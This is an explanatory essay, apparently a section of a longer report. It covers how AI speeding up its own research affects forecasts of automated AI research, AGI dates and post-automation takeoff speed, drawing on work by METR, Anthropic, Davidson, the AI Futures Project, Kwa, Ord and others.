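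In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's models of 15 July carried little catastrophic risk, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97-fold from the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

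No existing measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so deciding whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold required judgement.

Anthropic changed its judgement a few days after METR's reports appeared. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

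This makes sense for a safety rule, because a benchmark score comes only after people have finished the research behind a model. A company that waited for a clear trend would act late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

The announcement adds little evidence about how fast research is now. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also had reasons to err in either direction. Investors like a company that is speeding up, but a company that omits a known risk from a prospectus can face lawsuits. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, and the Mythos 5.2 system card repeated that more would follow soon.

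### Why do other measurements show less acceleration?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that AI progress was not accelerating. Among other reasons, he cited OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which looked flat to him. The best score on Epoch's index was still rising in a straight line, and Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in September. All of this can be true even if METR is right, because these observations concern different models, companies, tasks and periods.

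Outsiders see a company's progress late. Suppose a company's research doubles in speed in January, but the resulting improvements take six months to reach a public model. The company's public models improve at the old rate of 10 points a year in the first half of the year, and at 20 points a year in the second half. Over the whole year they gain 15 points, which is 1.5 times the old rate, although the company has been working at twice its old speed throughout. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, likewise argues that the acceleration is visible only if one counts internal models.

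A company can also speed up without making the industry's best score rise any faster. If one company starts the year 10 points behind the leader and gains 20 while the leader gains 10, they finish the year level. The best score has risen by 10 points, as in any other year, even though the trailing company has doubled its pace. If it keeps gaining 20 points a year, the best score will rise faster the following year.

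Whether a doubling is "sustained" depends on the period used for averaging. If a company's pace rises evenly from 1 to 2 over a year, its average is 1.5. Its leaders could truthfully report that progress was 1.5 times as fast as before, that they had seen no sustained doubling, and that research was now going twice as fast. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. This is lower than the 1.97 that METR derived from the August risk report, so the estimates differ at least partly because of their methods.

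METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, whereas a real research task may require an agent to work out what the problem is, notice that an early result is wrong, and change its plan. Models could improve quickly at the separate steps and still fail at the whole task. If a project has ten steps and a model completes each with a probability of 80 per cent, it finishes the project 11 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate at each step raises that to only 35 per cent, so a test that counts only finished projects would still show failure in most cases.

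Another approach is to look for faster progress in what AI produces. In an August 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Rush examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. That April, METR had classified contributions to a public contest in training a small language model by whether they came from people or agents. Anyone can check such records, and they measure finished results rather than hours or lines of code.

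But these records don't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Discoveries can become more frequent because more people are looking, and a surge of newly found security flaws does not by itself make the next model better. Of the three fields, only algorithm design feeds directly into AI research, and companies have good reason to keep better algorithms secret. If Anthropic's researchers find a training method that halves the compute they need, it will speed up the company's work at once, but it won't appear in any public record until somebody publishes it or another laboratory finds it too.

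## How do forecasts of AGI's arrival take the feedback into account?

To get from a measured speed-up to a date for AGI, a forecaster also has to estimate how much work remains and how AI's help will grow along the way. Some forecasters model that growth explicitly. Others extend a past trend, which already includes any help researchers were getting from AI, or ask experts for a date and let them make their own assumptions.

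### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson made the feedback central to his calculation in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked whether human-level AI would arrive without warning or many years after AI that was nearly as capable.

Davidson's model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Ten times as much compute and algorithms ten times as efficient make a hundredfold increase. According to the summary in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson first estimates the effective compute needed to train AGI, based on the human brain. He also estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can do all of them.

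The simulation then repeats a loop. The current level of effective compute determines how much of software and hardware research AI can do. That share, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI, determines how much research gets done. The simulation uses an equation like Jones's, in which ideas get harder to find, to calculate how much this research improves algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute for the next round.

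According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human work (weighted by economic value) to all of it in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. If AGI means AI that can do all of this work, about three of these four years of "takeoff" come before AGI.

A wider gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AGI makes this takeoff longer but can bring AGI sooner. Suppose AGI needs 100 million times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year until AI can do 20 per cent of tasks, then a hundredfold a year with AI's help. If AI reaches 20 per cent with a factor of 10,000 still to go, it does so after four years, and AGI follows two years later. If AI reaches 20 per cent with a factor of a million still to go, it does so after two years,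 and AGI follows three years later. Takeoff is a year longer in the second case, but AGI arrives after five years instead of six because AI starts helping earlier.

With Davidson's settings, his model gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that uses the same method, gives 2034. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone adjust the inputs to Davidson's model and see how the dates change.

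### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Its December 2025 model estimates a separate date for each of several milestones.

At the first milestone, Automated Coder, AI can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The project also defines this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, though the engineers could still be useful. At the next milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, AI can do all of AI research and makes human researchers obsolete. The project uses "AGI" for a later milestone, when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

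In the model, AI speeds up research through coding and research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, but its staff can code only 50. Automated coders can at most double the number of experiments. Better taste can still speed up progress after that, because doubling what each experiment teaches is worth as much as doubling the number of experiments. Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much from each experiment as a median one. Coding therefore provides much of the early acceleration in the model, and taste matters more once a shortage of chips limits what extra code can achieve.

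The December version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon to a length its developers thought sufficient. Kokotajlo first set this length at three years of skilled work, and later at one year. The model then adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff, which delays the milestone, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward.

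It also let the trend steepen for a reason unrelated to feedback. AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the authors expect each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the last. When Kokotajlo removed this steepening and kept his other settings, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. A steepening trend therefore does not necessarily mean that AI is speeding up research.

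In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model is far too sensitive to the shape of this trend. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls how the trend bends could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which its forecasters trust most, extrapolates coding uplift. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.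 The table shows how the date changes with the inputs.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Date at which uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably understated AI's benefit, so Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey, which probably overstated the benefit. This uncertainty about AI's current benefit shifts the forecast date by more than two and a half years.

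This simple method assumes only that uplift will keep growing as it has, and doesn't model the feedback. The full model includes both the speedup from AI's help and the drag from slower growth in compute and staff, yet it gives similar dates. Either both effects are small before coding is automated, or they roughly cancel.

### How much does the feedback change the date?

To isolate the effect of feedback, a forecaster would run the same model twice, once with AI's help growing as expected and once with that help held constant. The AI Futures Project has published a related comparison between its old and new models. One method in its *Timelines Forecast*, published with *AI 2027*, extended METR's time horizon trend to the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With median settings and an upward bend in the trend, that method gave January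 2027. The new model, from December 2025, gave December 2031.

The project attributes about two years of the five-year difference to weaker feedback before the milestone. The old model ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a lasting twofold uplift would have permanently doubled the growth rate of efficiency. Partly because of a bug, it also overestimated how much AI systems between the current ones and a superhuman coder would help. Updated trend estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for chips to run experiments each account for about one more year.

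Because the new model still includes some feedback, this comparison does not show what would happen without any. Kwa's simpler model is small enough to allow a rough calculation. In it, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

Ȧ = (L/(1 − f))<sup>α</sup>C<sup>ζ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

where L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI automates 90 per cent of them, each remaining task gets ten times as much human effort as it would with no automation. The share f rises with effective compute but never quite reaches 100 per cent.

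Kwa's median forecast is that AI will have automated 99 per cent of AI research by 2032. With each input set to the middle of his range, the equations give a date of early 2033. If AI's help with research stays at its January 2026 level, the date is late 2033, so growing feedback brings it forward by only about nine months.

In Kwa's model, automation has only a small effect on the speed of research because he gives labour much less weight than compute, which he expects to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. By the time AI has automated 99 per cent of tasks, each remaining task gets more than 60 times as much human effort as in January 2026, but this makes research only 2.4 times faster.

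Greenblatt's rule, which Kwa used in his later estimate of uplift at Anthropic, gives labour more weight. With a labour share of 0.55, the equations reach 99 per cent in autumn 2032 with growing feedback and in autumn 2034 without it. The date with feedback has barely changed, but feedback now brings it forward by two years. Two forecasters can therefore agree on when AI will automate research but disagree about how much AI will have contributed to reaching that point.

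These calculations cover only the period before AI research is automated. Feedback after that point could have a larger effect on the date of AGI. In January 2026 Kokotajlo expected AGI about a year after the Automated Coder, because by then AI would be doing much of the research. Human researchers alone might need far longer to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms the top experts in law, medicine and every other field. Under a more demanding definition of AGI, more of this highly automated research happens before AGI arrives, so the feedback can change the date more.

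### Counting the same help twice

A recent trend in AI progress already includes the effect of AI's help. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take people 16 hours, its time horizon doubles every four months, and AI research will be automated when the horizon reaches about 2,000 hours, or a year of work. That takes seven doublings. Suppose also that, during the period behind the trend, AI was already making progress 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Each doubling would then have taken 5.2 months without AI. Finally, suppose that from today onwards AI makes progress twice as fast as it would be without AI.

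| Calculation | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend unchanged | 4 months | 28 months |
| Divide the trend's doubling time by 2 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Divide the unaided doubling time by 2 | 2.6 months | 18 months |

The first calculation keeps AI's help fixed at 1.3-fold and gives a date ten months too late. The second counts that existing help twice and gives a date four months too early. A correct forecast requires knowing how much AI help the trend already includes, which is hard to measure.

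The AI Futures Project found that its own model had counted AI's help with research twice. The model assumed that effective compute had been growing at the rate human researchers would have achieved alone, and matched this rate to the observed growth in time horizons. Because some of that growth came from AI's help, the model overestimated how much each increase in effective compute lengthens time horizons. It then added AI's help to the future growth of effective compute, so its forecast date for the Automated Coder was too early. The project corrected the error in August 2026, because AI had begun to speed up research noticeably.

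After the correction, the project's three methods for dating the Automated Coder gave similar results, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But each method sets only how capable an Automated Coder must be. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, so an error in how it models the feedback would move all three dates in the same direction.

Another way to extrapolate is to measure how fast events are following the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75 per cent, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. This method assumes that the uplift from AI will grow as it does in the scenario, only more slowly. That is one of its weaker assumptions, because uplift had fallen further behind the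 scenario than most other measures.

### Automated research or AGI?

Many published dates are for automated coding or automated AI research rather than AGI. The table gives median forecasts, except for Davidson and GATE, where it gives each model's result with its authors' preferred settings.

| Forecast | Automated coding or AI research | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | – | 2040 |
| GATE | – | 2034 |
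| Kwa for METR, February 2026 | 2032 (99% of AI research) | – |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) | mid-2028 (coding) | about mid-2029 |
| Lifland, same update | mid-2030 (coding) | about mid-2033 |

The April update moved both men's dates about a year and a half earlier, because the project switched to METR's newer measure of time horizons, which showed them doubling faster than the old one had, and because Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Both reasons concern what AI can do, and the change did not depend on a new estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

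Kokotajlo's and Lifland's earlier forecasts had moved the other way, toward later dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 at the start of 2025 to December 2030 a year later. Lifland's went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035. In July 2025 Lifland pushed his median back by two years because of corrections to the project's model and evidence about the feedback, which suggested that AI could slow developers down.

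FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has compared several forecasters using a single definition of AGI: AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledges that this definition doesn't fit some of their forecasts well. The comparison shows when each forecaster became more or less optimistic, but their dates may differ partly because they meant different things by AGI.

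### Why do surveys give later dates?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports both groups' expectations for METR's time horizon and the factors they thought would enable or block AGI.

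The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, and without that condition it would be later. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80 per cent, and half of that chance comes before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 per cent. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians already include the possibility that AGI never arrives, so the gap between them and the experts is larger than the apparent 17 to 21 years.

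Differences in definition explain little of this gap. The institute's 90th-percentile standard is about as demanding as the AI Futures Project's requirement that AI match the top experts. Definitions matter more when 2050 is compared with a date for automated coding, but they still account for only one to three years of the gap, based on Kokotajlo's and Lifland's figures.

Wording can have a much larger effect within a single survey. In 2023, AI academics' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. A machine that met the first standard could presumably do most of the work covered by the second. Slow adoption may explain some of the 69-year gap, but the gap is so long that the respondents probably had not thought through how the two questions fit together.

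Feedback could in principle explain the whole gap between the surveys and the fast forecasts. Suppose AGI is 24 years away at today's pace, which would put it in 2050. If growing help from AI doubles that pace every two years, AGI arrives in about six and a half years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much work remains and still disagree by more than 17 years, because one expects a constant pace and the other expects this growth. But the AI Futures Model does not start with AGI so far away at today's pace. It gives early dates for automated coding mainly because it extrapolates rapid progress, and feedback contributes more after coding is automated.

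Asking forecasters what they would expect if AI passed a particular test can help show why their dates for AGI differ. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI-automated research was to cause rapid acceleration, given several hypothetical evaluation results. If people give similar answers but different dates for AGI, they probably disagree about when AI will pass the tests. If their answers differ for the same test result, they disagree about the feedback. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, but a larger survey could use the same approach.

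Experts may also expect compute to grow more slowly than it does in Kwa's model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the world's largest data centres would have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is growth of about 17 per cent a year, whereas compute in Kwa's model grows by 160 per cent a year until 2029. The experts were forecasting power, though, and compute can grow faster than power because chips become more efficient each year and AI can take over a growing share of data centres. Still, slower growth in compute would delay AGI even if everyone agreed about the feedback. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

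The fast forecasts may make the opposite mistake if they rely on tests that are easier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than those it can complete on METR's benchmark. He finds that the length of real-world tasks OpenAI's models could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts imply.

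The slower growth affects the date more than the lower starting point does. In the earlier example, a horizon that starts at one hour instead of 16 needs four more doublings, which adds 16 months to a 28-month wait. If the horizon also doubles every eight months instead of four, the total wait is more than seven years. But a few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend. The AI Futures Project also now gives most weight to coding uplift, so Naam's criticism affects its forecast less than it would have in 2025. However, much of the evidence for uplift comes from staff who tend to overestimate it.

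The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given dates assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. Survey respondents who allow for regulation or a pause should give later dates, even if they agree with the project on every technical question.

### Revisions since November 2026

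Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Christiano, who had long expected AI's help to grow gradually, now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

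In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews these changes and separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, explicitly disagreeing with the AI Futures Project, whose new forecast is evidently higher. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to full automation existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates but should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already described similar acceleration. Others doubt that METR's report justifies such a change. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones says the report "is missing too much" because Anthropic removed the most important evidence.

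In the project's simple uplift model, raising the present uplift from 2 to 2.5 brings the Automated Coder only three months closer. Shortening the doubling time has a much larger effect, so the growth rate of uplift could be the part of METR's finding that matters most. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. In August the project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months, because the model behind the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

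If Anthropic's progress has become faster, as METR concluded, there is less reason for that correction. With a doubling time of two months and an uplift of 2 in August 2026, the simple model reaches an uplift of 20 in spring 2027, a year earlier than with Kokotajlo's five months. That result depends on staff surveys that METR considers very weak evidence. Dividing the two months by METR's twofold speed-up would count the acceleration twice, because the surveys come mostly from the period in which METR found it.

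## What does takeoff after AGI depend on?

Once AI can do all of AI research, progress no longer depends on human labour. The AI share of research effort, s, reaches 1, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, r × s > 1, becomes r > 1, provided that a shortage of compute does not limit progress. Full automation may not coincide with AGI, but most models of takeoff start from full automation.

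Suppose λ, which reflects duplicated effort, is 0.6. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which by itself makes progress 2<sup>0.6</sup> = 1.52 times faster. But the remaining ideas are harder to find. If β is 0.3, this slows progress by a factor of 2<sup>0.3</sup> = 1.23, so progress ends up 23 per cent faster than before the doubling. If β is 0.9, the factor is 1.87, and progress ends up 19 per cent slower.

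If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, ten doublings take less than five months in the first case (where r is 2) and two and a half years in the second (where r is 0.67). Even in the slower case, AI becomes a thousand times more efficient in that time. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on the pace just after automation as well as on r, and on how long r stays above 1, because returns have to fall eventually.

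### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Epoch AI, for instance, found that each time the number of computer-vision researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, which makes r about 1.4.

Forethought's March 2025 comparison, which suggested that r is probably above 1, used evidence that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected on how quickly algorithms improve. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, the estimated doubling time was 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. Eth and Davidson shortened this to about 6 months to account for improvements made after the main training. Algorithms outside AI give less reason to expect such rapid progress to last, since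 nearly half the types in one study had barely improved over several decades.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes an r below 1. They argue that the data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them.

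Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace, as if researchers never duplicated one another's work. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years. Both calculations start from today's pace and leave out any jump when automation arrives, which would shorten these times.

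The more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits r into separate returns for making AI more efficient and for making it more capable. In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if both are above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. The return to efficiency is usually the lower of the two. The paper also reports that published central estimates of r range from 0.8 to 4.

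### Would the estimates hold for AI researchers?

All these figures come from a period when people did the research and compute was growing quickly. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to correct for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
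|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger machines | 1.7 |
| Developers will have found many of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting value of r is a direct measurement, and the adjustments to it are large enough to change the answer. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many doublings of the workforce are worth as much as one doubling of training efficiency. They chose 2, which lies between the 1.7 estimated from small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 estimated from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would make the final r about 1.0, right at the threshold, while using 2.5 would make it 1.5.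 They use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6.

Chan and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the authors who publish in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contribute. If the number of those people grew at a different rate from the number of authors counted, the estimate of r is wrong. Economists have tested these growth models mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. The models may fail when research labour grows a hundredfold in a year, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

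The estimates could also be too low, because an exceptionally capable AI researcher may contribute more than the models assume. Davidson and Houlden measure how much a somewhat better researcher adds and assume that each further step in ability adds as much again. This assumption is a guess beyond the human range, because nobody has data on researchers far better than the best humans.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

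Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour, but the same chips. Their median guess is that software progress will initially be 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32.

Davidson and Houlden based this range on several rough estimates. Five AI researchers, asked how much such a workforce would speed up all AI progress, gave answers from 2 to 20 times. A simple formula gave a 15-fold speed-up for software. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed by only 2.8, because they duplicate effort, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a figure below most of these estimates because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

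The simulation then follows the feedback loop with compute held fixed. It lowers r a little with each doubling, so that r reaches zero when software cannot improve further. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute, so software progress at 8 times the old pace delivers four years of overall progress in one year.

If every input is set to its median, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. By a rough calculation from the model's equations, AI in this case makes about four years' worth of progress in the first year and little more than one year's worth in the second. So takeoff can start fast and be mostly over within a year, even without any outside obstacle.

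Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation with many combinations of inputs. The table compares their results with the chances if progress stayed at its initial pace. Those chances follow from their range for the initial speed-up.

| Progress, measured at the recent pace | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial pace never changed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth within a year | 57% | 60% |
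| At least 10 years' worth within a year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the chances are almost the same with and without acceleration, apparently because the runs that speed up and those that slow down roughly cancel out. The main result, a 60 per cent chance of at least three years' progress in one year, therefore depends mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Acceleration has more effect on whether that progress is concentrated in a few months, which would leave governments and companies much less time to respond.

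Three years of progress is a lot, about as much as separated GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, from ChatGPT. The simulation leaves out new chips, which would add further progress.

### How far away are the limits?

There must be a limit to how efficient AI can become, because no algorithm will make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist. To estimate how far away this limit is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10<sup>28</sup> calculations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> over the years in which a person learns. AI could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Both numbers are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden allow for an improvement of between 100 and 1 million times.

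They then consider how much better a learner could be than a human. People live too briefly to make full use of their brains, which might account for a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and learning methods that biology cannot use might add 3 to 100. The low ends of all their factors multiply to almost 10<sup>4</sup> and the high ends to 10<sup>14</sup>. They lowered the upper figure to 10<sup>10</sup>, partly because some of the factors may overlap. In total, AI software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten after full automation, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

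One critic objected that these inputs are guesses and that the mathematics makes them look better founded than they are. The critic asked, for example, why Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, and not 300 or 3 million, since known physics hardly constrains it. Davidson agreed that this part was especially speculative and that a wider range would be reasonable, but replied that explicit numbers let other people see and change the assumptions. When he raised the upper limit on improvement beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

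The objection therefore weakens the estimates of extreme outcomes most. A moderately fast takeoff could happen even if the limits are not distant, but it requires a large initial speed-up, and the estimate of that speed-up relies heavily on a few researchers' guesses.

Returns might also fall faster than the simulation assumes. If most of the remaining improvements require enormous experiments, r could drop below 1 while software is still far from its limit. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that acceleration would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Returns could instead stay high until only a tenfold improvement remains.

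Ord adds that a limit may apply only to a particular method. For example, the best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than the best possible program on the same chips. A system can also lack data about some part of the world. Takeoff could therefore stop well short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows, or pause until someone finds a new method.

### A faster forecast

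*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, relies less on r. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with no AI help and no additional training compute, then divides that time by the expected speed-up from AI.

| Milestone | Median date, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Pace of software progress with AI, compared with humans alone |
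|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no wait) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

The stage covers 19 years of work at the human pace in about four months. It would take nine months at a constant 25 times that pace, but the speed-up grows tenfold along the way. This acceleration fits more than a century of human research into about a year.

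The median dates are highly uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and their interval for the last 95 years of human work runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, and they have since published a newer model. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a takeoff faster than the median in *AI 2027* at about 20 per cent.

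If AGI means AI that matches top experts in nearly all cognitive work, part of the forecast's one year comes before AGI. A superhuman coder may still need people to choose experiments, and even a superhuman AI researcher may not match the best lawyers or doctors. Quoting the forecast as "one year from AGI to superintelligence" therefore overstates how long Kokotajlo and Lifland expected that part to take.

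### Generation time

When r is above 1, the standard growth equation predicts infinite efficiency at a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating feedback as instantaneous. In practice, an improvement must be built into a new system before it can help produce the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If the feedback is continuous, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If each round of self-improvement takes a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date because a finite number of finite gains, however large, has a finite sum.

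To reach infinity by some date, a system would have to complete infinitely many generations before it. An example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985 shows how this could happen. If computers double in speed after two years, and researchers running on them then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

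by which time speed has doubled infinitely often. Merely shrinking towards zero is not enough. If the generations took 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length would have no limit, and infinity would never arrive.

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any finite amount. Even shrinking gains can be enough if the generations get shorter quickly enough.

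Ord considers it very unlikely that generation time can shrink to zero. A model can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains soon run out. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to feed back into the system, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. If there is a minimum generation time and each generation adds a fixed percentage, Ord expects progress to accelerate as generations get shorter, then settle into very fast exponential growth, and finally level off near a limit.

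This makes growth to infinity implausible but doesn't make takeoff slow. As Ord points out, a constant tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year. Someone measuring progress during takeoff might also be unable to tell whether it was heading to infinity. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent is faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite at every date if the pattern continued.

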